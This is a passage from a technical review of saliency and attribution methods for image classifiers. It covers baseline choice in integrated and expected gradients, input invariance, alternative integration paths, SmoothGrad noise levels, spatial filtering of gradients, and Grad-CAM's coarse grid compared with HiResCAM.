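Averaging over baselines adds a second integral to the first. Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, estimates both at once. For each sample it draws a baseline $x'$ from a distribution $D$ and a point $\alpha$ on the path between 0 and 1, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right].$$

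Completeness still holds, but the average output over the baselines replaces the single baseline's output, so the scores sum to $F(x)-\mathbb{E}[F(x')]$. In the example of the dark and the bright pixel, uniform random baselines give each pixel ⅜, so the dark pixel is no longer invisible. Convergence is slower, however, and with the same number of samples the sum of the scores stays further from its target than with one fixed baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues regard it as a matter of taste whether avoiding colour-blindness justifies the slower convergence.

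Averaging over baselines does not completely remove the blindness to pixels that match the baseline colour. For a linear model $F=\sum_i w_ix_i$, expected gradients gives pixel value $i$ the score $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average baseline value at that position. A pixel with the average colour therefore scores zero, whatever its weight. The effect should be weaker in deep networks, because their slope varies with the baseline, but expected gradients probably still underrates mid-grey objects.

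The same calculation gives a worse result for Gaussian baselines. They centre on the image, so $\mu_i=x_i$ and every pixel scores zero under a linear model, apart from the effect of cutting the noise off at the limits. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the formula resembles SmoothGrad with the gradient multiplied by the noisy input, and suggest that SmoothGrad maps may be smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels. However, this version of SmoothGrad gives $w_ix_i$ for the linear model, so the two methods measure different things.

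Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels that scored highest under each baseline, and recorded how fast the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them with the same blur width of 20. This suggests that the fill value in a test can favour a matching baseline. When they removed a box around the map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because most objects are near the middle of the image. They drew no conclusion about which baseline is best.

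The ranking doesn't carry over to other data either. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar removal test with four attribution methods on five tables of records, such as credit card transactions and emails. Uniform and maximum distance baselines often struggled to beat random baselines, while constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines were competitive. They suggest that a baseline works better the closer it is to the distribution of the data. The constant baseline's success fits this explanation if the constant was zero, because they had rescaled each continuous column to an average of zero, which would make the baseline the average record.

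### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which two maps should be identical. They trained a network to 98.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value, so that black is −1 and white is 0.

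The second network has the same weights as the first, and only the biases of its first layer differ. If $m$ is the shift, $w$ a neuron's weights and $b$ its original bias, the new bias is $b-w^{T}m$, and

$$w^{T}(x+m)+(b-w^{T}m)=w^{T}x+b.$$

Every neuron after that receives the same input as before, so the two networks return the same outputs for corresponding images and have the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues propose that an attribution method should therefore produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

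The plain gradient gave the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. With an image of zeros, the maps differed because zero is black for the first network, so only the digit's strokes can receive attribution, and white for the second, so only the background can. Applying SmoothGrad, which averages over noise, to zero-baseline integrated gradients did not remove the difference. With the lowest pixel value in the dataset as the baseline, the maps were the same, because that value is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, and both mean black.

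Kindermans and colleagues then showed that the black baseline can also fail. They added a checkered pattern to every image, instead of subtracting 1 everywhere, and again adjusted the biases to cancel the change. The lowest pixel value is a single number, so subtracting it leaves the pattern in place, and the checks appeared in the map. In another version, they added a hand-drawn cat designed to appear in the map of gradient times input, limiting it to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. With both the black and zero baselines, integrated gradients included the cat in the explanation for a digit, although the network's bias had cancelled it completely.

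One objection is that the baseline is also an image and should be shifted with the data. If the baseline becomes $x'+m$ when the image becomes $x+m$, their difference stays the same, and so does the slope at every corresponding point of the path. The maps are then identical for any shift, including the cat. Equivalently, explaining the second network from a baseline of zeros is the same as explaining the first network from the baseline $-m$, which is a white image for the first shift. The experiment therefore compares two baselines for what is in effect one model, so the maps can be expected to differ.

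Kindermans and colleagues nearly concede this. They explain that the black baseline works because it is computed after the shift, and acknowledge that normalizing the data to undo the shift would solve the problem for many of the methods. But they doubt that normalization would be enough for every transformation, and they call for a way to choose baselines that doesn't depend on case-by-case fixes.

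The objection successfully defends the formula, but it doesn't help a user who leaves the baseline at a default of zeros without checking which colour zero represents. A cat in the map of a digit is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar mistake in an audio or language model could easily go unseen. Input invariance also doesn't narrow the choice of baseline, because black, white, blurred and random baselines all satisfy it as long as they shift with the data.

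### Changing the path

Much of the recent work keeps a conventional baseline but changes the path. The path matters as much as the baseline in the product example. If we go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ by raising $x_1$ and then $x_2$, all the credit goes to $x_2$, because the product stays at zero until $x_2$ moves.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, start from the complaint that the straight line introduces an image's coarse shapes and its fine noise at the same rate. They treat the difference between image and baseline, one colour channel at a time, as a matrix and split it by singular value decomposition:

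$$x-x'=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Each term is a pattern formed by multiplying one column profile by one row profile, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. In photographs, the strong patterns mostly hold large shapes and the weak ones hold texture and noise. The path adds the strong patterns first. The setting $\omega$ controls how much these additions overlap, from one after another near 0 to all at once at 1, which gives the straight-line path. Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

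A further experiment tested how much the baseline matters, using ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet images. The comparison includes Guided Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. The measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
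| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral method scores best with the zero and blurred baselines, and the guided method scores best with the mean-colour baseline. Plain integrated gradients comes last with two of the baselines but beats the guided method with the blurred one. Changing only its baseline from zero to blurred almost doubles its score.

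The new method's spectral path improves on the straight line by 0.189 with a zero baseline, but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues follow common practice and give plain integrated gradients a black baseline, so most of the gap there might disappear if the plain method started from a blurred image. Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path of gradual deblurring, scored 0.312 in that comparison, against 0.159 for the plain method. The plain method scored 0.304 from a blurred baseline, which suggests that the starting image accounts for most of that difference too, unless the test is biased towards blurred baselines.

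The spectral method's scores vary least across the three baselines, by 0.032 compared with 0.147 for plain integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but it is evidence only that the average test score is robust. The individual maps could still differ a good deal, as LIME's maps did with different random seeds even though its average score barely changed.

The new path also adds a setting, the overlap. For ResNet18 on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, raising the overlap from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.363, below the 0.379 of plain integrated gradients. The results were generally stable for overlaps between 0.3 and 0.5.

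The spectral path can also violate the symmetry axiom. Kim and colleagues prove a different property, that the map rotates or reflects with the image if rotating or reflecting the image never changes the classifier's output. Take a two-by-two image with three white pixels and a black one at the bottom right, a black baseline, and a model that multiplies the two top pixels. The model treats those two pixels alike and both are white, so plain integrated gradients gives each ½. If the spectral path adds the patterns strictly one after the other, it gives the top-left pixel 0.28 and the top-right pixel 0.72. Partway along, it also makes the top-left pixel 17 per cent brighter than white.

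### Changing the reference

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) try to avoid choosing a baseline image. They define the absence of information as a model prediction that gives all $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$. Their method changes the photograph step by step until the prediction is close to uniform, then integrates the gradients along this path.

The method defines its route in terms of predictions, then finds images that follow it. It takes the square root of each class probability, which turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and follows the shortest arc from the current prediction to the uniform one. Martino and Tschiatschek justify this arc by arguing that, up to scale, only one measure of distance between such predictions satisfies a standard requirement of statistics. At each step, the method looks for a small change to the image that moves the prediction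 to the next point on the arc. Many changes would do this, including adversarial changes that people cannot see, so the method limits the size of each step and penalizes rough changes and rough images.

The image at the end of the route, $x_T$, still acts as a baseline in place of $x'$, and the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x_T)$ up to numerical error. Many images have a near-uniform prediction, and which one the method reaches depends on the step limit and the smoothness penalty, the two settings to which its results were most sensitive. Tightening the step limit typically made the sum of the scores more accurate but left the final prediction further from uniform. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the target is also a choice. A user could instead aim for a tie between two classes to examine why the model preferred one to the other.

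FRInGe was compared with ten established methods on six ImageNet networks. On five of them, it had the highest average on a measure of whether the size of the attribution scores matches the change in the model's confidence as pixels return to the image. Blur Integrated Gradients led on insertion and deletion scores. For ResNet-18, its insertion score was 0.563, compared with 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for plain integrated gradients. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the test, which hides pixels by blurring them, may favour a method whose path consists of blurred images.

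## SmoothGrad and filtering: how much smoothing

SmoothGrad needs no baseline image, but the user must choose how much noise to add, and that choice determines which blurred version of the classifier the map explains.

### The gradient of a blurred function

Let $f$ be the class score and $p_\sigma$ the density of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Define a new function whose value at an image is the average class score over all its noisy copies:

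$$f_\sigma(x)=\int f(x+\epsilon)\,p_\sigma(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

The blur applies to the function and not to the photograph, so no pixel mixes with its neighbours. Since the noise does not depend on $x$, the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\int \nabla f(x+\epsilon)\,p_\sigma(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from $n$ noisy copies. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, prove that the estimate has no systematic error and converges to $\nabla f_\sigma$ as $n$ grows. This limit depends only on the shape and width of the noise. Zhou and colleagues also construct four alternatives to the Gaussian shape. The same reasoning applies to NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image and so explains an average over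 many slightly altered networks.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derive a second formula for the same quantity, with no gradient in it:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

These are also the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the class scores of the noisy copies. In the limit, SmoothGrad therefore gives the same map as a version of LIME that weights every copy equally and adds noise to pixel values instead of hiding superpixels. The noise level sets how far from the photograph the linear model has to fit.

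All of this assumes signed gradients. If the software squares the gradients or takes absolute values before averaging, the result is generally not the gradient of $f_\sigma$.

### Sample count and default settings

The error from using only $n$ copies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of copies needed. The bound grows with the square of the largest gradient but only with the logarithm of the number of input values. In their experiments, which included online shopping and finance data, they needed far fewer copies than the bound.

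Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps with different sample counts, so they measured sampling error around the expected map at a fixed noise level. Their comparison can't show how much the expected map changes with the noise level.

Smilkov and colleagues based their default of 10 to 20 per cent noise on maps of a single network, Inception v3, and found that the best level depended on the image. Choosing the level by eye is risky because people tend to prefer the map that outlines the object most clearly, whether or not the classifier uses that outline.

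More noise also makes maps more stable across similar images. Agarwal and colleagues show that the bound on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change between nearby images is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the bound. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable.

### Two pixels that change places

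A function of two pixels is enough to show how the noise level can decide which one comes first:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sin(x_1)+0.1\sin(20x_2)\quad\text{at }(0,0).$$

The first pixel produces a large, slow wave and the second a small, fast ripple. The plain gradients are $\cos(0)=1$ and $2\cos(0)=2$, so the second pixel ranks higher. Averaging $\cos(k\epsilon)$ over Gaussian noise gives $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the SmoothGrad scores are $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ and $2e^{-200\sigma^2}$.

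| Noise level σ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The two scores are equal at $\sigma=\sqrt{\ln 2/199.5}\approx 0.059$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 6 per cent noise.

Both rankings are valid, because SmoothGrad ranks pixels by the effect of small changes when the noise level is low and by the effect of large changes when it is high. Raising $x_2$ by 0.02 changes the output almost twice as much as raising $x_1$ by 0.02. But changing $x_1$ by 1 moves the output by 0.84, while the ripple from $x_2$ can never move it by more than 0.1.

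Sampling error adds to this. At $\sigma=0.05$, the score of $x_2$ from 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.13 and its lead over $x_1$ is only 0.21, so roughly one run in twenty would rank the pixels in the wrong order for that noise level. With 800 copies such errors would almost disappear, but the ranking at $\sigma=0.15$ would still be the reverse of the ranking at $\sigma=0.05$.

Changing the noise level can even flip the sign of a single pixel's score. For $f(x)=\sin(x)-0.1\sin(20x)$ at 0, the plain gradient is $-1$, and SmoothGrad at $\sigma=0.15$ gives $+0.97$. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) show SmoothGrad maps of a ResNet-50 in which some pixels switch sign between noise levels.

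### Frequencies along a pixel's value

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain such reversals by splitting the classifier's response to each pixel into waves of different frequencies. Frequency here means how fast the output rises and falls as one pixel gets steadily brighter, not how fine the detail in the photograph is.

In the notation of the example, a wave $A\sin(kx)$ adds $A\,k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$ to the score at zero. The factor $k$ comes from taking the gradient and amplifies fast waves, while the exponential comes from the noise and suppresses them. Their product is a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies and weakens those on either side. The filter peaks at $k=1/\sigma$, so it passes waves near $k=20$, the frequency of the ripple, most strongly at $\sigma=0.05$, and waves near $k=7$ at $\sigma=0.15$. Without noise, fast waves are amplified but not suppressed,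 which is how Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the scattered look of plain gradient maps.

They also argue that two maps of one image can contradict each other. If two pixels contribute equally in total but at different frequencies, the one with the higher frequency scores higher at low noise levels and lower at high ones. Someone who looks at only one noise level sees only one frequency band, and may be tempted to pick the band that matches what they expected.

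Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend averaging squared gradients. Averaging signed gradients can miss a pixel that affects the output. For $f(x)=-x^2$ at 0, any change to the pixel lowers the output, but the slopes on the two sides cancel, so SmoothGrad scores the pixel zero at every noise level. Averaging the squared gradients gives $4\sigma^2$.

But their proof of the contradiction is for squared gradients, and it relies on a formula in which noise suppresses fast waves in those too. The sine example does not fit that formula. The mean squared slope for $x_2$ is $2(1+e^{-800\sigma^2})$, which never falls below 2, while the one for $x_1$ never exceeds 1, so the ranking never flips. Squared slopes are never negative, so they can't cancel when averaged as signed slopes do. The band-pass account is sound for signed SmoothGrad. The squared maps of real photographs that Mehrpanah and colleagues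 show do change a great deal with the noise level, but some of that change must have another cause. Perhaps strong noise moves the image into regions where the network's slopes are different.

### A rule for the noise level, and an average over levels

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two methods that don't require the user to choose a noise level. The first selects the level whose frequency band best matches the classifier's own frequencies, as measured by cosine similarity. For Gaussian noise, this means computing the average squared gradient at each noise level, multiplying it by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and picking the level where the product is largest. The multiplier compensates for the filter getting weaker as the noise grows. They call the resulting level optimal only in the sense that it extracts the most information by this measure, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.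 The rule also relies on the questionable formula for squared gradients.

The second proposal, SpectralLens, averages the squared-gradient maps over many noise levels, drawn uniformly between zero and an upper limit.

Choosing the upper limit on noise still requires judgement. A classifier's predictions should become less certain as noise increases. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's predictions did so at first, but became more confident again as the images got noisier. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this partly to the noisy images being unlike anything in the training data. They set the limit just before confidence began to rise again, because the maps looked worse beyond that point.

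In the sine example, the upper limit on the noise level changes which input ranks first. If we average the signed scores uniformly over noise levels from 0 to 0.10, $x_2$ ranks first, with 1.20 against 1.00 for $x_1$. Extending the range to 0.15 puts $x_1$ first, with 1.00 against 0.83.

The test results are mixed. Mehrpanah and colleagues removed pixels from 10,000 ImageNet images in order of attribution and recorded the deletion score, where lower is better. All three rows of the table use squared gradients. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

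| Noise level | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 per cent | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| Chosen by the rule for each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| Averaged over levels | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The old default ranks first on ResNet-50 and last on the transformer. Under either proposal, two people with the same network and photograph would produce the same map, which is useful. But agreeing on a noise level doesn't show that it is the right one, and the ResNet-50 column contains no evidence that it is.

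### Noise outside the valid range

The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push pixel values outside the valid range, for example by making a black pixel darker than black. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 samples each and 20 per cent noise. On average, 12.62 per cent of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every image was affected.

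Zhou and colleagues call this share of invalid inputs the "inherent noise" of SmoothGrad, as taking more samples does not reduce it. The name assumes too much, because the share measures only how many inputs are invalid, not how much they distort the map. That distortion depends on how the network responds to values absent from its training data. Some implementations may avoid invalid inputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as keeping every noisy copy within the valid range. If the software does this by clipping, it introduces a smaller distortion, since at 20 per cent noise a black pixel would become brighter by 8 per cent of the range on average.

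Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel its own noise level, proportional to its distance from the nearer end of the range. At their recommended setting, the noise level is that distance divided by 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel gets about 22 per cent noise and a pure black or white pixel gets none. This keeps nearly all the copies valid, but it makes the amount of smoothing depend on colour. Changing a pixel's noise level reversed a ranking in the sine example, so under AdaptGrad two pixels that the classifier treats identically could receive different scores because one is darker.

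### Frequencies across the image

SmoothGrad averages over pixel values. Another way to reduce speckle in a map is to smooth it across the image, so that neighbouring pixels get similar scores. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called FORGrad. The paper also uses the word "frequency", but to mean how rapidly the gradient varies from one pixel to the next.

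SmoothGrad and spatial filtering can each change a map that the other leaves unchanged. A linear classifier whose weights alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ like a checkerboard has the same gradient at every input, so SmoothGrad returns the checkerboard unchanged at every noise level, while a filter that removes fine spatial detail leaves an almost blank map. The reverse happens with a classifier that adds up $0.1\sin(20x_i)$ over all pixels, applied to an image in which every $x_i$ is 0. The gradient is 2 at every pixel, so the spatial filter changes nothing, but SmoothGrad at $\sigma=0.15$ reduces every score to 0.02. In real networks, gradients that vary rapidly across pixels also tend to vary rapidly as the input changes, according to Mehrpanah and colleagues.

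Muzellec and colleagues found more fine spatial detail in maps from gradient methods than in maps from methods that only observe the classifier's outputs. They traced much of this detail to the layers that reduce the resolution of the network's feature maps. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small window, so during backpropagation the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value and the other positions get zero. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally among all positions in the window.

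Three comparisons support this explanation. In a ResNet-50, the share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer whether or not the network was trained, so training can't be the cause. The share was much lower when Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, but they also replaced the strided convolutions, which skip positions as they move across the grid, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. VGG16, which has no strided convolutions, showed a similar pattern. When they made its max-pooling windows move one position at a time instead of two, the added detail decreased, though going from two to four made little difference.

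Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show that a stride alone can produce a pattern in the gradient, even when the image has none. They apply a two-by-two filter, with three weights of $+1$ and one of $-1$, to a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels, moving it two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is $-1$ for one pixel in every two-by-two block and $+1$ for the other three.

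FORGrad removes all detail in the gradient above a cut-off frequency. For each combination of network and attribution method, Muzellec and colleagues choose the cut-off with the best average faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion) on 1,280 images. They then use the same score to evaluate the results, which is circular even though the images are different. In one of their examples the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. That leaves roughly as much detail as a grid of 10 to 20 cells a side.

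The table gives the faithfulness score before and after filtering. The last column gives the results of repeating the ResNet-50 test with removed pixels filled with random noise instead of zeros.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ResNet-50, noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
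| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.18 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |

With zeros as the fill value, filtering brings SmoothGrad's score on ResNet-50 close to the 0.41 scored by RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image. Filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds for 100 images, while RISE took 626. SmoothGrad's large gain from filtering also suggests that adding noise had left much fine spatial detail in place.

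The gains depend on the fill value, the network and the measure. With noise as the fill value, SmoothGrad's improvement shrinks from 0.14 to 0.03. The transformer benefits less, which Muzellec and colleagues expected because it has no max-pooling. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered integrated gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07. A second measure, which correlates the scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute that to a bias in the measure, on which random scattered maps score 0.31 and random smooth ones only 0.14.

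### Artefact or real behaviour

Muzellec and colleagues describe the fine detail as contamination, whereas Smilkov and colleagues left open whether it was real.

Backpropagation computes the slope of the function that the network implements, so the pattern can't be a calculation error. In the example with the two-by-two filter, raising one of the pixels with a gradient of $-1$ does lower the output. Although the pattern comes from the architecture and not from training, the architecture helps to produce every prediction. The experiment with untrained networks therefore shows that the pattern carries little information about what the network has learned, but leaves open whether the pattern affects what the network does.

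Muzellec and colleagues tested the second point by using the gradient to predict the class score of a slightly altered image:

$$f(x+\epsilon)\approx f(x)+\epsilon\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

When they replaced the gradient with a filtered one, the error stayed close to its original size and well below the error with shuffled or all-zero gradients. They conclude that the removed detail carries no information, but this can't be true of every change to the image. Let $h$ be the part of the gradient that a sharp filter removes. Adding $th$ to the image, for small $t$, changes the class score by about $t\lVert h\rVert^2$, while the filtered gradient predicts no change. The test supports the narrower conclusion that fine detail matters little for the kinds of alteration they tried. This conclusion doesn't extend to adversarial changes, because an attacker can choose $h$ as the direction.

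Herdt and colleagues found evidence for the opposite view. They replaced nearly all the strided convolutions in a ResNet-50 with layers that shrink the grid more smoothly, trained to imitate the originals. Accuracy barely changed, from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent, and the maps became less noisy. But averaged over three ImageNet networks, the maps' deletion score was 11.8 per cent higher, which is worse. They suggest that the original networks do rely on some pixels more than others because of the stride, and that the smoother versions spread their reliance more evenly. In a second experiment, they left the networks unchanged and only averaged the gradient over one-pixel shifts. This raised the deletion score by 16.2 per cent, while the insertion score improved by less than 1 per cent.

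Smoothing made the deletion score worse, but this may not mean that the fine detail was meaningful. A control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues suggests that scattered maps get better deletion scores whatever they contain. Random maps scored 0.138 when their high values were scattered and 0.205 when they formed a smooth blob. The plain gradient, at 0.127, did only slightly better than random scatter. Blanking isolated pixels all over a photograph probably damages it more than blanking one region of the same area, so part of the loss that Herdt and colleagues measured may come from the smoothed map being less scattered.

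The fine detail is probably real but irrelevant to most users' questions, because it describes how the output responds to tiny changes in individual pixels. Much of it is also specific to a single training run, as the retraining experiment by Woerl and colleagues showed. A researcher who wants to know what networks of one design generally learn from their training images therefore has good reason to smooth it away. Someone studying how easily an attacker could fool one particular network has reason to keep it, especially since smoothing made the maps of an ordinary and a robust classifier look more alike.

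Choosing how much to smooth is hardest when an auditor is looking for a spurious cue of unknown size. A watermark several dozen pixels wide should survive either kind of smoothing, but a faint pixel-level pattern left by one hospital's scanner might not, and a clean map would then give false reassurance. Drawing the map at several noise levels is a partial safeguard. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a compact version called ArgLens, which records the noise level at which each pixel's squared-gradient score is highest. In one photograph of an animal, the nose peaked at a higher noise level than the rest of the head, which they interpret as the network treating the nose as the more stable feature. They caution that these levels are comparable only within a single image, so an auditor can't use the levels from one scan to set a threshold for the next.

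## Grad-CAM's coarse grid, image size and cropping

Grad-CAM maps lack the fine detail that SmoothGrad and spatial filtering remove from gradient maps, because Grad-CAM computes its scores on the small grid near the end of a convolutional network. The grid's size depends on the network, the layer and the image size.

### From 224 pixels to 49 scores

ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, so a 224×224 image shrinks to grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells a side. Neighbouring cells in the last grid are $2^5=32$ pixels apart in the image, a distance called the total stride.

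The last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds up the weighted maps, which reduces 100,352 values to 49 scores. It then sets negative scores to zero, and software enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels.

The enlargement usually works by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the scores at up to four of the nearest cell centres. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, calculate that this step produces 99.9 per cent of the values in the final map. Interpolation makes the map look more precise but adds no information, since anyone with the 49 scores can redraw it exactly. If only one cell has a positive score, the map shows a smooth bump 64 pixels across that fades from the centre outwards, as if the central pixels mattered most. An object 19 pixels wide, like the smaller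 tennis ball in the patch-size experiment, would fit inside the cell, and the map couldn't show where in the cell it lay. The peak of an interpolated map always lies at a cell centre, so there are only 49 places it can be.

*Chester* (2019) describes a chest X-ray classifier that runs in a web browser. The paper reports that class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, produced a map too coarse to locate an enlarged heart precisely.

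### What one cell responds to

A cell covers a 32-pixel square of the picture, but its value can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field. Each convolution combines neighbouring cells from the layer below, and those cells have already combined neighbours of their own. If layer $l$ has a filter $k_l$ cells wide, and the cells it reads are $J_{l-1}$ pixels apart in the image, the width of the receptive field grows as

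$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,J_{l-1}.$$

The first filter in ResNet-50 is 7 pixels wide, so $R=7$. It has a stride of 2, so the next layer, which pools over windows three cells wide, adds $2\times 2=4$ pixels. By the end of the network, each three-cell filter adds 64 pixels. In the original version of ResNet-50, $R$ reaches 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image.

A high score in the top-left cell therefore doesn't prove that the network used the pixels under it. The pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence, so the cell's position is still informative. But the map doesn't show how far the influence extends.

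Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields. In ResNet-50, stopping one stage earlier gives a 14 by 14 grid, and stopping two stages earlier gives 28 by 28. But earlier layers detect patterns, such as edges and textures, that are common to many classes. The average gradient also becomes a worse summary, because the rest of the network may use the same pattern differently in different places. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested Grad-CAM at every depth of seven convolutional networks, using composite pictures in which only one quarter showed the class in question. Grad-CAM located that quarter poorly except near the final layer.

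The choice of layer thus changes what the map shows as well as how sharp it is. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (2016) makes this point for a related method and suggests using a coarse map to find a malignant area in stained tissue and a fine one to check the classifier's decision. Poly-CAM instead combines earlier and later layers, and according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), its sharper maps remain competitive on insertion and deletion scores.

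A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid, which is finer than ResNet-50's last grid. However, each patch can use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards, so its receptive field is the whole image. Many transformers classify from one extra token that belongs to no patch. In these models, the patch outputs of the last block don't affect the class score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer.

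*FeatUp* (2024) trains a separate upsampler to enlarge the transformer's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before the map is drawn. The resulting maps scored better on tests that hide parts of the image. But the added detail comes from the upsampler, so an edge in such a map may follow the object closely even if the classifier's features didn't locate the object that precisely.

### What averaging the gradients hides

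Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it assumes that a pattern counts equally wherever it appears. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show how this can highlight places that contributed nothing. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

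$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k .$$

Suppose a feature map has three cells, all of value 2, with gradients 4, 0 and −1. Grad-CAM multiplies each cell by the average gradient, which is 1, so it scores the cells 2, 2 and 2. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and scores them 8, 0 and −2. If the class score is the sum of the cells weighted by these gradients, it equals 6, and HiResCAM's scores are the three terms of that sum. Grad-CAM highlights the second cell, which added nothing to the class score, and the third, which lowered it.

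The same reasoning proves Draelos and Carin's main claim. When a network ends in a single fully connected layer, the class score is $y^c=\sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b$. Its gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$, so the HiResCAM values of the cells add up to the score minus the constant $b$. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the last feature maps instead of the image, so it also gives zero to any activation that is zero.

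Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps, after rescaling, on ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. These networks average each feature map over all its cells before the final layer, so every cell in a feature map has the same gradient and averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin had to remove this averaging step from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare the methods. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither method is guaranteed to highlight the locations the network used.

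On 1,449 validation photographs, the mean distance between Grad-CAM's map and the correct division of the score ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, as the proof requires, so these results measure how much the two methods differ and don't independently test HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps still overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, with 31.8 per cent overlap on the modified ResNet compared with 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and more often called the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, and more focused on the object in most classes.

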